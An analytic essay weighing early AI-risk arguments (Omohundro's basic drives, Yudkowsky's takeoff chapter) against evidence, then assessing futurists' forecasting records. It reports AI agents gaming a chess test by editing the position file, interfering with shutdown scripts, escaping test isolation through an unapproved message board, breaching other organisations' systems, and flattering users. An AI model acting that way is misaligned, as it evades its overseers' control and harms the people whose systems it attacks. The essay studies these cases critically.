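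*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) goes further. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power could lead it to do anything in the outside world.

"The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed carefully. The argument doesn't fit chess programs well. Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, only chooses moves. But in 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told language models with access to a computer to beat Stockfish, and some of them tampered with the file that recorded the position instead of trying to win on the board. These models could take actions on a computer, and nobody had restricted them to legal moves. Omohundro's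 argument fits agents like these fairly well, and AI companies are now building agents.

Palisade also reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a series of maths problems. They did so less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This roughly matches Omohundro's reasoning, since a model that has been shut down can't finish the problems, but it is much milder than a machine fighting for its existence. The models may just have learned in training to prioritise finishing the task. There is also little sign of the single, consistent utility function. A language model's apparent preferences can change with the wording of the question, and it doesn't go back and make them consistent.

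### Yudkowsky's chapter

Eliezer Yudkowsky began the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006). He imagined researchers accumulating algorithms that worked, much as natural selection accumulates mutations, until the resulting system was intelligent. They would believe it was friendly without deeply understanding how it worked. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself "if you know you don't know".

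The first half of this describes the present quite well, since engineers can't look at a trained network and see why it made a decision. Researchers such as Chris Olah can identify some of what happens inside one, which is more than Yudkowsky's remarks about opacity suggested, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and certify that it is safe.

The second half fits less well, because the companies' leaders have mostly not assumed that their systems are friendly, and several have signed public warnings. Their overconfidence has been about smaller matters, such as whether a test environment was sealed.

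He wasn't thinking of neural networks here either. In the same draft, he says the early researchers who thought a layered network trained with backpropagation would be intelligent were like alchemists. He imagined a safe AI that would repeatedly rewrite itself while preserving its goal exactly. He ruled out evolutionary programming, which develops programs through random variation, because the resulting code does what you ask most of the time but may also do something else. That description fits the trouble with trained networks well too.

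Nothing remotely like the catastrophe in the chapter has happened. Yudkowsky's AI acquires molecular nanotechnology within about a week and can then rearrange the solar system. It threatens people because they are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else", not because it is hostile to them.

### Tanks and smiling faces

The early advocates also claimed that human values are very hard to specify. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old and probably apocryphal story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs it had not seen before, but failed in use. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story to make the general point that a system with this kind of flaw passes every test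 until the circumstances change.

Yudkowsky applied the point to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, that a superintelligent machine should learn from human happiness, which it would recognise in people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a microscopic picture of a smiley as a smiling face, in which case it might fill the galaxy with these pictures.

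Hibbard complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with a particular kind of neural network. He also thought the example absurd, because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a happy person. Yudkowsky answered with a variation on the tank story, in which the researchers wanted to sort sunny days from cloudy ones but used the same photographs and labels. A network that learned to spot tanks would then have failed. Nothing in the photographs or labels shows which distinction the researchers wanted, so a cleverer network wouldn't necessarily learn the right one.

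The evidence from language models supports Hibbard on part of this exchange. A model trained on a large share of what people have written usually interprets "tank" and "happy" the way people mean them, and nobody had to write human values down first. If somebody asks a chatbot how to get as many paperclips as possible, it suggests suppliers. Today's models follow ordinary instructions, including vague ones, better than many people who had read about the paperclip factory expected.

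In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that the machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, then use the happiness it recognised to train its actions. This closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a second network to predict what people prefer.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a clever machine was always going to understand people, and that the hard part is making it act on what they want. His reversed tank story supports them, because it is about what the training rewards. A model trained on human feedback is rewarded for answers that people rate highly, which are not quite the same as good answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company explained that it had started giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As in Hibbard's smiling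 face example, but on a small scale, the system had learned to produce a sign of satisfaction. The problem was easy to fix, because users noticed it within days and OpenAI restored the old version.

So a machine that causes disaster by taking an order too literally looks less likely than it did in 2008, at least if people build it from language models. But it is now a familiar engineering problem for a machine to pursue something slightly different from what its makers intended. How bad that problem could become depends on how much the machine can do before somebody corrects it.

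### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation*, published the next month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used a message board that nobody had approved to communicate with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

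Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

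This is the best evidence so far for Omohundro's argument. The agents at Hugging Face treated the limits of a test as a problem to solve and broke into other people's computers in pursuit of a goal as harmless as a score. Nobody had programmed them to want access to another company, and they did not act out of malice. Sceptics of the 2000s who thought a machine would only do what its programmers told it to do would have found these reports hard to explain.

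There are also good reasons not to read too much into these cases. People had set the agents to hack, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong thing than if an agent booking flights had done it. The British test took place in a simulation with safeguards off, so it shows what the model might do but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. The agents were trying to get a result in a short task, and METR's account does not describe a plan to take power from people. People also stopped the agents. OpenAI contained its agents and paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its outside cyber evaluations.

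The companies' risk ratings mostly measure what a model can do, often for a person who means harm, rather than how likely it is to escape its makers' control. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A "Critical" rating is therefore better evidence that AI has become powerful than that the early advocates were right about why it is dangerous. OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to their concern. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal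 tests.

Researchers have observed that agents sometimes break limits to get a result. Nobody has died in these cases, and people could still switch the systems off. The catastrophe that the advocates predicted requires a machine to break limits on such a scale that nobody can reverse the effects.

### The missing step

Early versions of the argument relied on a sudden takeoff. In his chapter, Yudkowsky gave four reasons to expect a sharp jump in machine intelligence. The gap between a fool and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. Human ancestors became far more effective without any sudden change in selection pressure. An AI might suddenly acquire much more hardware by taking over computers on the internet. And self-improvement might have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction.

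Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting the first. At Yudkowsky's figure of 0.9994, the total is about 1,667. At 1.0006, it has no limit. A minute difference in *k* could therefore separate a useful program from an intelligence explosion, and the first AI to cross the threshold of 1 might be beyond anyone's reach before a second one crossed it. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody had to get friendly AI right "on the first try".

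Ben Garfinkel writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that takeoff was arguably the central premise of the early case for AI risk. Writers often began by arguing that it would be fast enough for one AI to gain a decisive advantage, and based the rest of their case on that. Many people in the field no longer find the arguments for a sudden takeoff compelling. Garfinkel thinks the case made in the early 2010s suggested a real risk but had very important gaps. Yet Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% then, and he tended to write as though the argument had almost no gaps.

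Garfinkel makes a similar complaint about the theorem that Omohundro had used and that Yudkowsky put at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Rohin Shah and other AI safety researchers objected that it has little or no bearing on how a real AI would behave. Armstrong and colleagues had already explained part of the problem. Any series of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be strange enough, so you can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises one. The argument for danger needs the extra assumption that the machine's goals will be simple and that it will sacrifice everything else to them.

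Yudkowsky allowed for being wrong about takeoff. If there were no sharp jumps, he wrote, people could switch to making sure that most AIs were friendly, and the work done for the harder case would still help, just as a bridge built for trucks can also carry cars. That is a sensible approach, provided someone can solve the harder case.

The incidents of 2026 fit a gradual account of AI danger better than a sudden one. If one AI were going to cross a threshold and take over within weeks, there might be no earlier series of failures for companies to study. These failures give people a chance to learn, which removes one of the more frightening parts of the original argument. Some danger remains, because a company can fix each problem only after it appears and may have trained a more capable model by then.

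Some gaps in the arguments have persisted. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little to support them. Almost none of the papers considered what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, electricity, data centres and the companies that own them. Some treated consciousness as the point at which AI becomes dangerous and took for granted that it would emerge. The criticism about consciousness doesn't apply to Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who needed only a system that acts to achieve goals. The criticism about physical dependence does apply to them, since a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet and has nanotechnology within a week allows little time for supplies to arrive. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil found their papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and they assessed assumptions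 and rhetoric, not how AI systems behave.

### Barnett's dilemma

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is sceptical of the strongest warnings, argued that a worry people could state in the nineteenth century can't rest on technical facts about deep learning, and that if the worry does rest on such facts, nobody foresaw it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares seem to want to claim both foresight and a basis in those facts. They have warned about AI for decades, and they advertised their 2025 book with the claim that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone.

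Barnett argues against the claim that disaster is likely, rather than the claim that it is possible. He gave the example of someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% by abstract reasoning and raises it to 95% after seeing deep learning. Most of that person's concern comes from deep learning, even though abstract reasoning first made them worry. If they were at 95% all along, their concern didn't come from deep learning, and technical arguments about how networks learn are irrelevant to it.

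The usual reply is that deep learning changed the expected date of advanced AI but not the core argument. The chance of a catastrophe within thirty years is the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes badly if it does. If the second chance stays at 25% and deep learning raises the first from 20% to 80%, the overall risk rises from 5% to 20%, even though nobody has learned anything new about how dangerous such a machine would be. One of Barnett's opponents pointed out that on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, a search for "deep learning" gave two results and a search for "utility function" gave five pages.

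Barnett answered that anyone who had always expected AI to arrive eventually shouldn't grow more worried just because time passes. This is right if the danger is the same whenever AI arrives, but wrong if safety research takes decades, because then an earlier arrival is more dangerous.

Another reader answered the dilemma more directly. On Yudkowsky's view, a good outcome requires a detailed theory of how to put human values into a machine, and deep learning worries him because it may produce a powerful machine without that theory. His "nightmare scenario" of 2008 was an early version of this claim about method. He could see that neural networks were opaque without foreseeing how well they would work. Burden and colleagues similarly describe the modern alignment problem, which is how to get AI to do what people intend, as a refinement of the old concerns. The dilemma is weaker than it looks,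 because new machines can provide evidence for an old argument.

If the core argument about danger doesn't depend on deep learning, its advocates can't count the success of deep learning as evidence that they were right. The behavior of trained systems can be evidence for or against the argument. One participant in the discussion said that language models had made him somewhat more optimistic about safety, but that the recent move to training agents by reward on long tasks had made him somewhat more worried. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence so far.

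### What the early safety research left behind

There was very little technical research on AI risk before 2012. When Yudkowsky searched the literature for his chapter, he found mostly short, non-technical papers that didn't refer to one another and shared no major source except Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Yudkowsky's first attempt, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), was more ambitious. In it he tried to describe the design features and "cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would need. About five years later, he announced the new chapter as the standard introduction to the subject and asked people to redirect any links from the old work to it. The chapter explains the problem at length but gives an engineer almost nothing to build. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky's technical work from the early 2000s has turned out to have little clear use for AI development.

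The institute was planning for a program whose goal people would write down and whose code would preserve that goal through many rewrites. A company can't find a trained network's goal in its code, so a method for protecting a written goal doesn't immediately help. People who worked with neural networks developed the tools that companies now use, such as training on human feedback and the study of networks' insides, after AlexNet. Some of those people got their worry from the early advocates, but not their methods. Yudkowsky had used Hibbard as his example of what not to do, but Hibbard's 2004 design is closer to current practice than the institute's.

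The early advocates' ideas about what to look for have been more useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside evaluators tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources, two things Omohundro's chess robot does. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that his theory could be valuable even if it was wrong, as supply and demand curves are to economists, because designers could start from the simplified machine and explain how theirs would differ. Since the summer of 2026 that has been a fairly practical exercise, because an agent's designers now have to explain why it would stay inside the test.

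## How much an early warning proves about those who gave it

Dylan Matthews trusts the early advocates more than he used to because they took AI seriously before he did. Whether that added trust is justified depends on how often people with no special insight would have seemed just as prescient.

A likelihood ratio can measure how much an early warning proves about the person who gave it. The ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Here the observation is that a boom began within twelve years of a warning, since AlexNet came twelve years after the Singularity Institute was founded. The two hypotheses are that the person who gave the warning had some skill at timing and that she had none.

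The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the boom was equally likely to begin in any year of a century. If a forecaster has no skill at timing, the chance that the boom begins within twelve years of her warning is 12%. Suppose the chance is 60% for a skilled forecaster. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 12, or 5.

The odds that the forecaster was skilled, given the boom, are the odds you would have given beforehand multiplied by the ratio. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of skill had odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 5 raises those to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. Someone who started at 1% only gets to about 5%, so two people who disagreed about the forecaster before the boom can reasonably still disagree after it.

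### Choosing the warning afterwards

That calculation assumes you picked the forecaster before you knew what would happen. Most people who now praise the Singularity Institute went looking for early warnings about AI after AI had become important, and in 2000 there were other warnings to choose from. In April of that year, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in a Wired essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species".

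Suppose five people raise five unrelated alarms, and each alarm has the same 12% chance of being followed by a boom within twelve years. The chance that all five miss is 0.88⁵, or 53%, so the chance that at least one person looks prophetic is 47%. If all five are skilled, each with a 60% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The ratio of the two chances falls to about 2, and the person who started at 20% should now end at about 34%. With three alarms, the number in Joy's subtitle, the ratio would be about 3.

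Knowing what became of the other alarms helps a lot. Suppose one person raised all five and exactly one proved right. The chance of that is 36% if she has no skill but less than 8% if she has it, because a skilled forecaster would usually have got more than one right. The ratio is now about 0.2, so her whole record is evidence against skill, even though it includes the hit that made her famous. Two hits out of five would give a ratio of about 2.3 in her favour. Yudkowsky's forecast of destructive nanotechnology by 2010 should therefore be counted, although it had nothing to do with neural networks.

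Deciding what counts as a hit is harder than the arithmetic. Joy seems to have one hit out of three, but an admirer could claim two, because the gene-editing method CRISPR also dates from 2012.

A conditional warning gives no date, so the chance of a deep learning boom by 2012 is the same whether the warning is right or wrong about the danger. If that chance is 12% either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the boom shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the warning. The behaviour of machines can change it, because agents are more likely to break out of a test to find out how they are scored if Steve Omohundro was right about AI drives than if he was wrong, though nobody can reliably estimate how much more likely.

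### The Extropians

A fair count of misses should start with a group of people and include everything they predicted. The Extropians are an obvious choice. They were libertarian technology enthusiasts who argued on a mailing list in the 1990s, and their members included Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. An Observer cover story, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and reported that they wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans and the air.

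In *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok says he read through the Extropians' archive and was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk they had covered by 1996. He also revisited forecasts from 1995, in which seven Extropians, including K. Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when there would be self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. As of October 2026, neither indefinite lifespans nor such machines exist.

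Drexler had also given a date for something easier to measure. In a 1993 prediction, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions about the internet, he expected that by around 2015 electronic devices would shrink to the size of molecules and "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". On a generous count, a good phone in 2015 matched a few of the supercomputers of 1993, and its transistors were still much larger than most molecules. Drexler was right that pocket computers would become very powerful by 1993 standards, but he overestimated their power by a factor of at least a hundred thousand.

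Some Extropians avoided this kind of mistake by not giving dates. In 1998, a reporter wrote that futurists rarely worry about how or when their predictions will come true. Max More, who co-founded the movement's institute, complained about this description on the mailing list, in an exchange preserved in *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998). He said he had only refused to predict when a major advance in life extension would come, because nobody could predict the timing of the breakthroughs it depended on. That was sensible, but it also means we can't judge him by whether the advance came on time.

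The Extropians picked some good subjects. They were discussing AI, and the group included three of the people most often suspected of inventing Bitcoin. But they were at least as excited about life extension and nanotechnology, which have so far disappointed them. By this very crude count, about half of their big subjects succeeded, which is respectable for such strange subjects, though their predictions about timing look much worse.

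### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The Extropians are one small group, and several of them were early advocates, so we can't infer from their record what to expect from futurists in general. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, but he later came to think that AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics often replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, and Karnofsky (2022) set out to check this claim in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

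He wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for predicting it correctly, so he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He says he vaguely remembered the phrase, searched for it and took the names that came up. Arb Research, a small consultancy, then set aside their fiction and collected every prediction it could find in about a third of their non-fiction.

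Arb marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each one's difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky used only predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years. His hit rate is the share that were correct, leaving out the ambiguous ones. The last column covers only predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5.

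| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Asimov also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke was fairly solid, although many of Clarke's correct predictions were just that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein did badly, and some of his successes were safe bets, such as the absence of time travel.

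The software engineer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion a few months later. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarises him as arguing that futurists' record is "overall quite bad" and that this counts against today's long-range forecasts too. Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He scored Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. The other five's predictions were mostly too vague, too few or too far off to score, and he thought poorly of most of those he could judge.

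He then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, and admitted that choosing them from memory could bias the results. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Caplan's score is a good reason not to rank people by hit rate alone, because anyone can get a high rate by predicting that nothing much will happen.

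Luu and Karnofsky disagree partly because Karnofsky looked at serious predictions that novelists made in passing, while Luu looked mostly at people who forecast for a living. Luu thinks such people often apply one big idea to every subject, rarely examine their past errors, and use a few lucky hits to sell their next predictions.

But the scoring probably matters more than the choice of forecaster. Kurzweil's admirers quote an accuracy of 86% for the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%.

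Arb's scores were also open to argument, and readers went through individual entries when they discussed Karnofsky's post on LessWrong. In 1949 Heinlein had written that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb had marked this wrong, even though Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961, because the passage is about elderly couples retiring to the Moon. Arb had marked Heinlein correct for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, but changed this to ambiguous when a reader objected. Arb's data collector agreed that most of the entries were nothing like modern forecasting questions, which people word so that anyone can check the outcome.

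In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of the ten predictions it could match with Arb's, the model gave seven the same score as Arb had and generally scored the rest lower, but ten is a tiny sample. Accuracy also depends on how ambiguous predictions are counted. If they count as misses, Asimov's accuracy falls to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

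Karnofsky admits that there is no benchmark for a good score and that readers have to judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. One reader doubted that the sample was as neutral as Karnofsky hoped, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to join the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist who often discussed the future on television.

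Karnofsky's title seems about right for Asimov and Clarke, and Luu's verdict seems about right for professional futurists, though he may have scored them harshly. Neither supports the claim that long-range prediction is always hopeless or gives much reason to trust someone just for being a futurist.

### Knowing what but not when

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time, wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will prove technologically feasible. He thought futurists were much better at judging feasibility but tended to expect technologies too soon. He also thought they had little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which inventions would make commercial sense.

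If he is right, the early advocates are typical futurists, who foresaw that powerful AI was possible but were bad at predicting when it would arrive. However, he called this an impression, and when nobody had settled whether a technology was feasible, he went by which way informed opinion was moving. His example was human-level AI, where he saw opinion moving towards Alan Turing and I. J. Good and away from Hubert Dreyfus. His general rule is therefore partly based on the case we want to judge with it.

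Feasibility is also easier to predict, because a prediction that something is possible has no deadline. A reader gave the example of airships. People proposed them in the seventeenth century, someone flew one in the mid-nineteenth, and factories were producing them shortly before the First World War. So the prediction that they were feasible proved right after about two hundred years. But nearly everyone was wrong about what airships would do. They were no good at capturing cities or sinking navies, and as passenger transport they were far more dangerous than aeroplanes. The warning that AI is dangerous is a prediction about consequences, which Muehlhauser thought futurists were bad at predicting.

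In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a famous work of professional futurism that listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by that year. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) discusses a later study in which eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

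Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered other readings, but concluded that they expected nearly all the forecasts to come true and so were hugely overconfident. He would not say whether 45% was a good success rate, because nobody had asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

Karnofsky draws a milder lesson from the same figures. He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they stated all of them with great confidence. In his view, past forecasters were mostly overconfident rather than lacking in insight. That fits Yudkowsky rather well, since his choice of subject showed insight and his dates were overconfident.

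Larger samples are hard to assemble. Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that Open Philanthropy hired to study long-range forecasts, extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents but could use only 423 of them for statistics. If almost half of the forecasts in published documents can't be analysed statistically, a few dozen remarks from mailing lists won't be enough to draw fine distinctions between people.

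### Trains, electricity and the millennium bug

A common argument against the early advocates is that people have always panicked about new technology. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a panel at the DealBook Summit that everything from trains to electricity was "considered the end of the world at some point". If that were true, a warning about AI would be one of a very large number of similar warnings, any of which could come true by luck, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

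Nobody seems to have warned that trains or electricity would end the human race. People did fear these technologies, but the fears were of madness and electrocution. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with good reason. In 1889 a lineman called John Feeks died when he touched a supposedly low-voltage wire. A writer sympathetic to AI safety looked for a warning of extinction from either technology and found none. The search relied mainly on Google and chatbots, so a historian might still find an example, though probably not a serious argument for how it would happen.

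Machines have caused a few real end-of-the-world scares. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The people who understood the machine could explain why it was safe, and many eminent physicists agreed with them. The AI field had no comparable explanation when its own panel met in 2009.

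The millennium bug is a more awkward case for both sides. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, and people feared that banks, power grids and even nuclear weapons would fail when 1999 became 2000. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the problem, and little went wrong, so people have cited it as a false alarm ever since. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm, so a count of false alarms will include some warnings that worked. The early advocates can't claim this for AI yet, because nobody has shown that their warnings prevented anything.

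The closest comparison is probably nanotechnology. Some of the people who warned that it could destroy humanity, including Yudkowsky, also warned early about AI. So the record of informed extinction warnings about technology is far shorter than Guo suggested, but this doesn't help the early AI warners much, because some of them also gave one of the warnings that proved wrong.

The same writer asked on Twitter for examples of AI safety advocates who had predicted a catastrophe by a date that has since passed, and received none that were specific enough. The lack of examples is a fair answer to people who accuse these advocates of raising false alarms about AI, but it doesn't cover nanotechnology.

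### Trusting the same people now

Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and an early advocate puts it at 95%. You think there is a 20% chance that he is someone whose estimates you should simply adopt. Averaging the two estimates with those weights gives 23%. Applying the ratio of 2 from the five-alarm example raises your trust in him to 34% and the average to about 36%. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why people argue so much about old mailing lists. When someone's estimate is so far from yours, a modest change in how much you trust him can change your own estimate a lot.

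Someone who notices an important technology early won't necessarily be good at predicting how it turns out, though the calculation assumes so. Mike Darwin was a pioneer of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. In 1981 he correctly predicted that Alcor, a cryonics organisation he knew from the inside, would get into trouble over the terms it had promised to early members. In 1988 he and a colleague, Steve Harris, published a long forecast of medicine in 2008. They got most of it wrong, and medicine advanced more slowly than they expected.

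The better forecasters Luu studied knew their subject deeply and usually had a record of learning from mistakes. He found that people with one favourite idea did badly whether or not the idea was correct. By that standard, Shane Legg's views on when and how people will build AI deserve more weight than Yudkowsky's. The standard is less useful for deciding whose estimate of the danger to prefer, because nobody has a record of predicting what machines cleverer than people would do.

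People who took an early interest in AI came to different conclusions about it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate about the future of AI in January 2026 between four veterans of the Extropians' list, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky. More proposed a "proactionary principle" in opposition to the precautionary principle, which he considers disastrous. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. Both discussed these technologies early, on the same list, so being early isn't a reason to trust one over the other.

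Karnofsky says forecasts about AI are reason enough to take the idea of a most important century seriously, even if they are only as good as Asimov's or possibly as bad as Heinlein's. He expects them to be better, since the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, considered counterarguments and practised putting probabilities on their beliefs. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, guessed in reply that they would be somewhat worse than the novelists', because people who write long reports and surveys want to look respectable. Another reader thought the novelists were a poor guide, because predicting a machine that takes over scientific research is much wilder than predicting a phone with a screen.

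Karnofsky's threshold seems reasonable for deciding whom to listen to. Matthews could have met it in 2015 by hearing the advocates out, without accepting any of their probabilities. Accepting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster would require much more evidence than one good choice of subject in 2000, alongside a bad forecast about nanotechnology and a bad date for AI.
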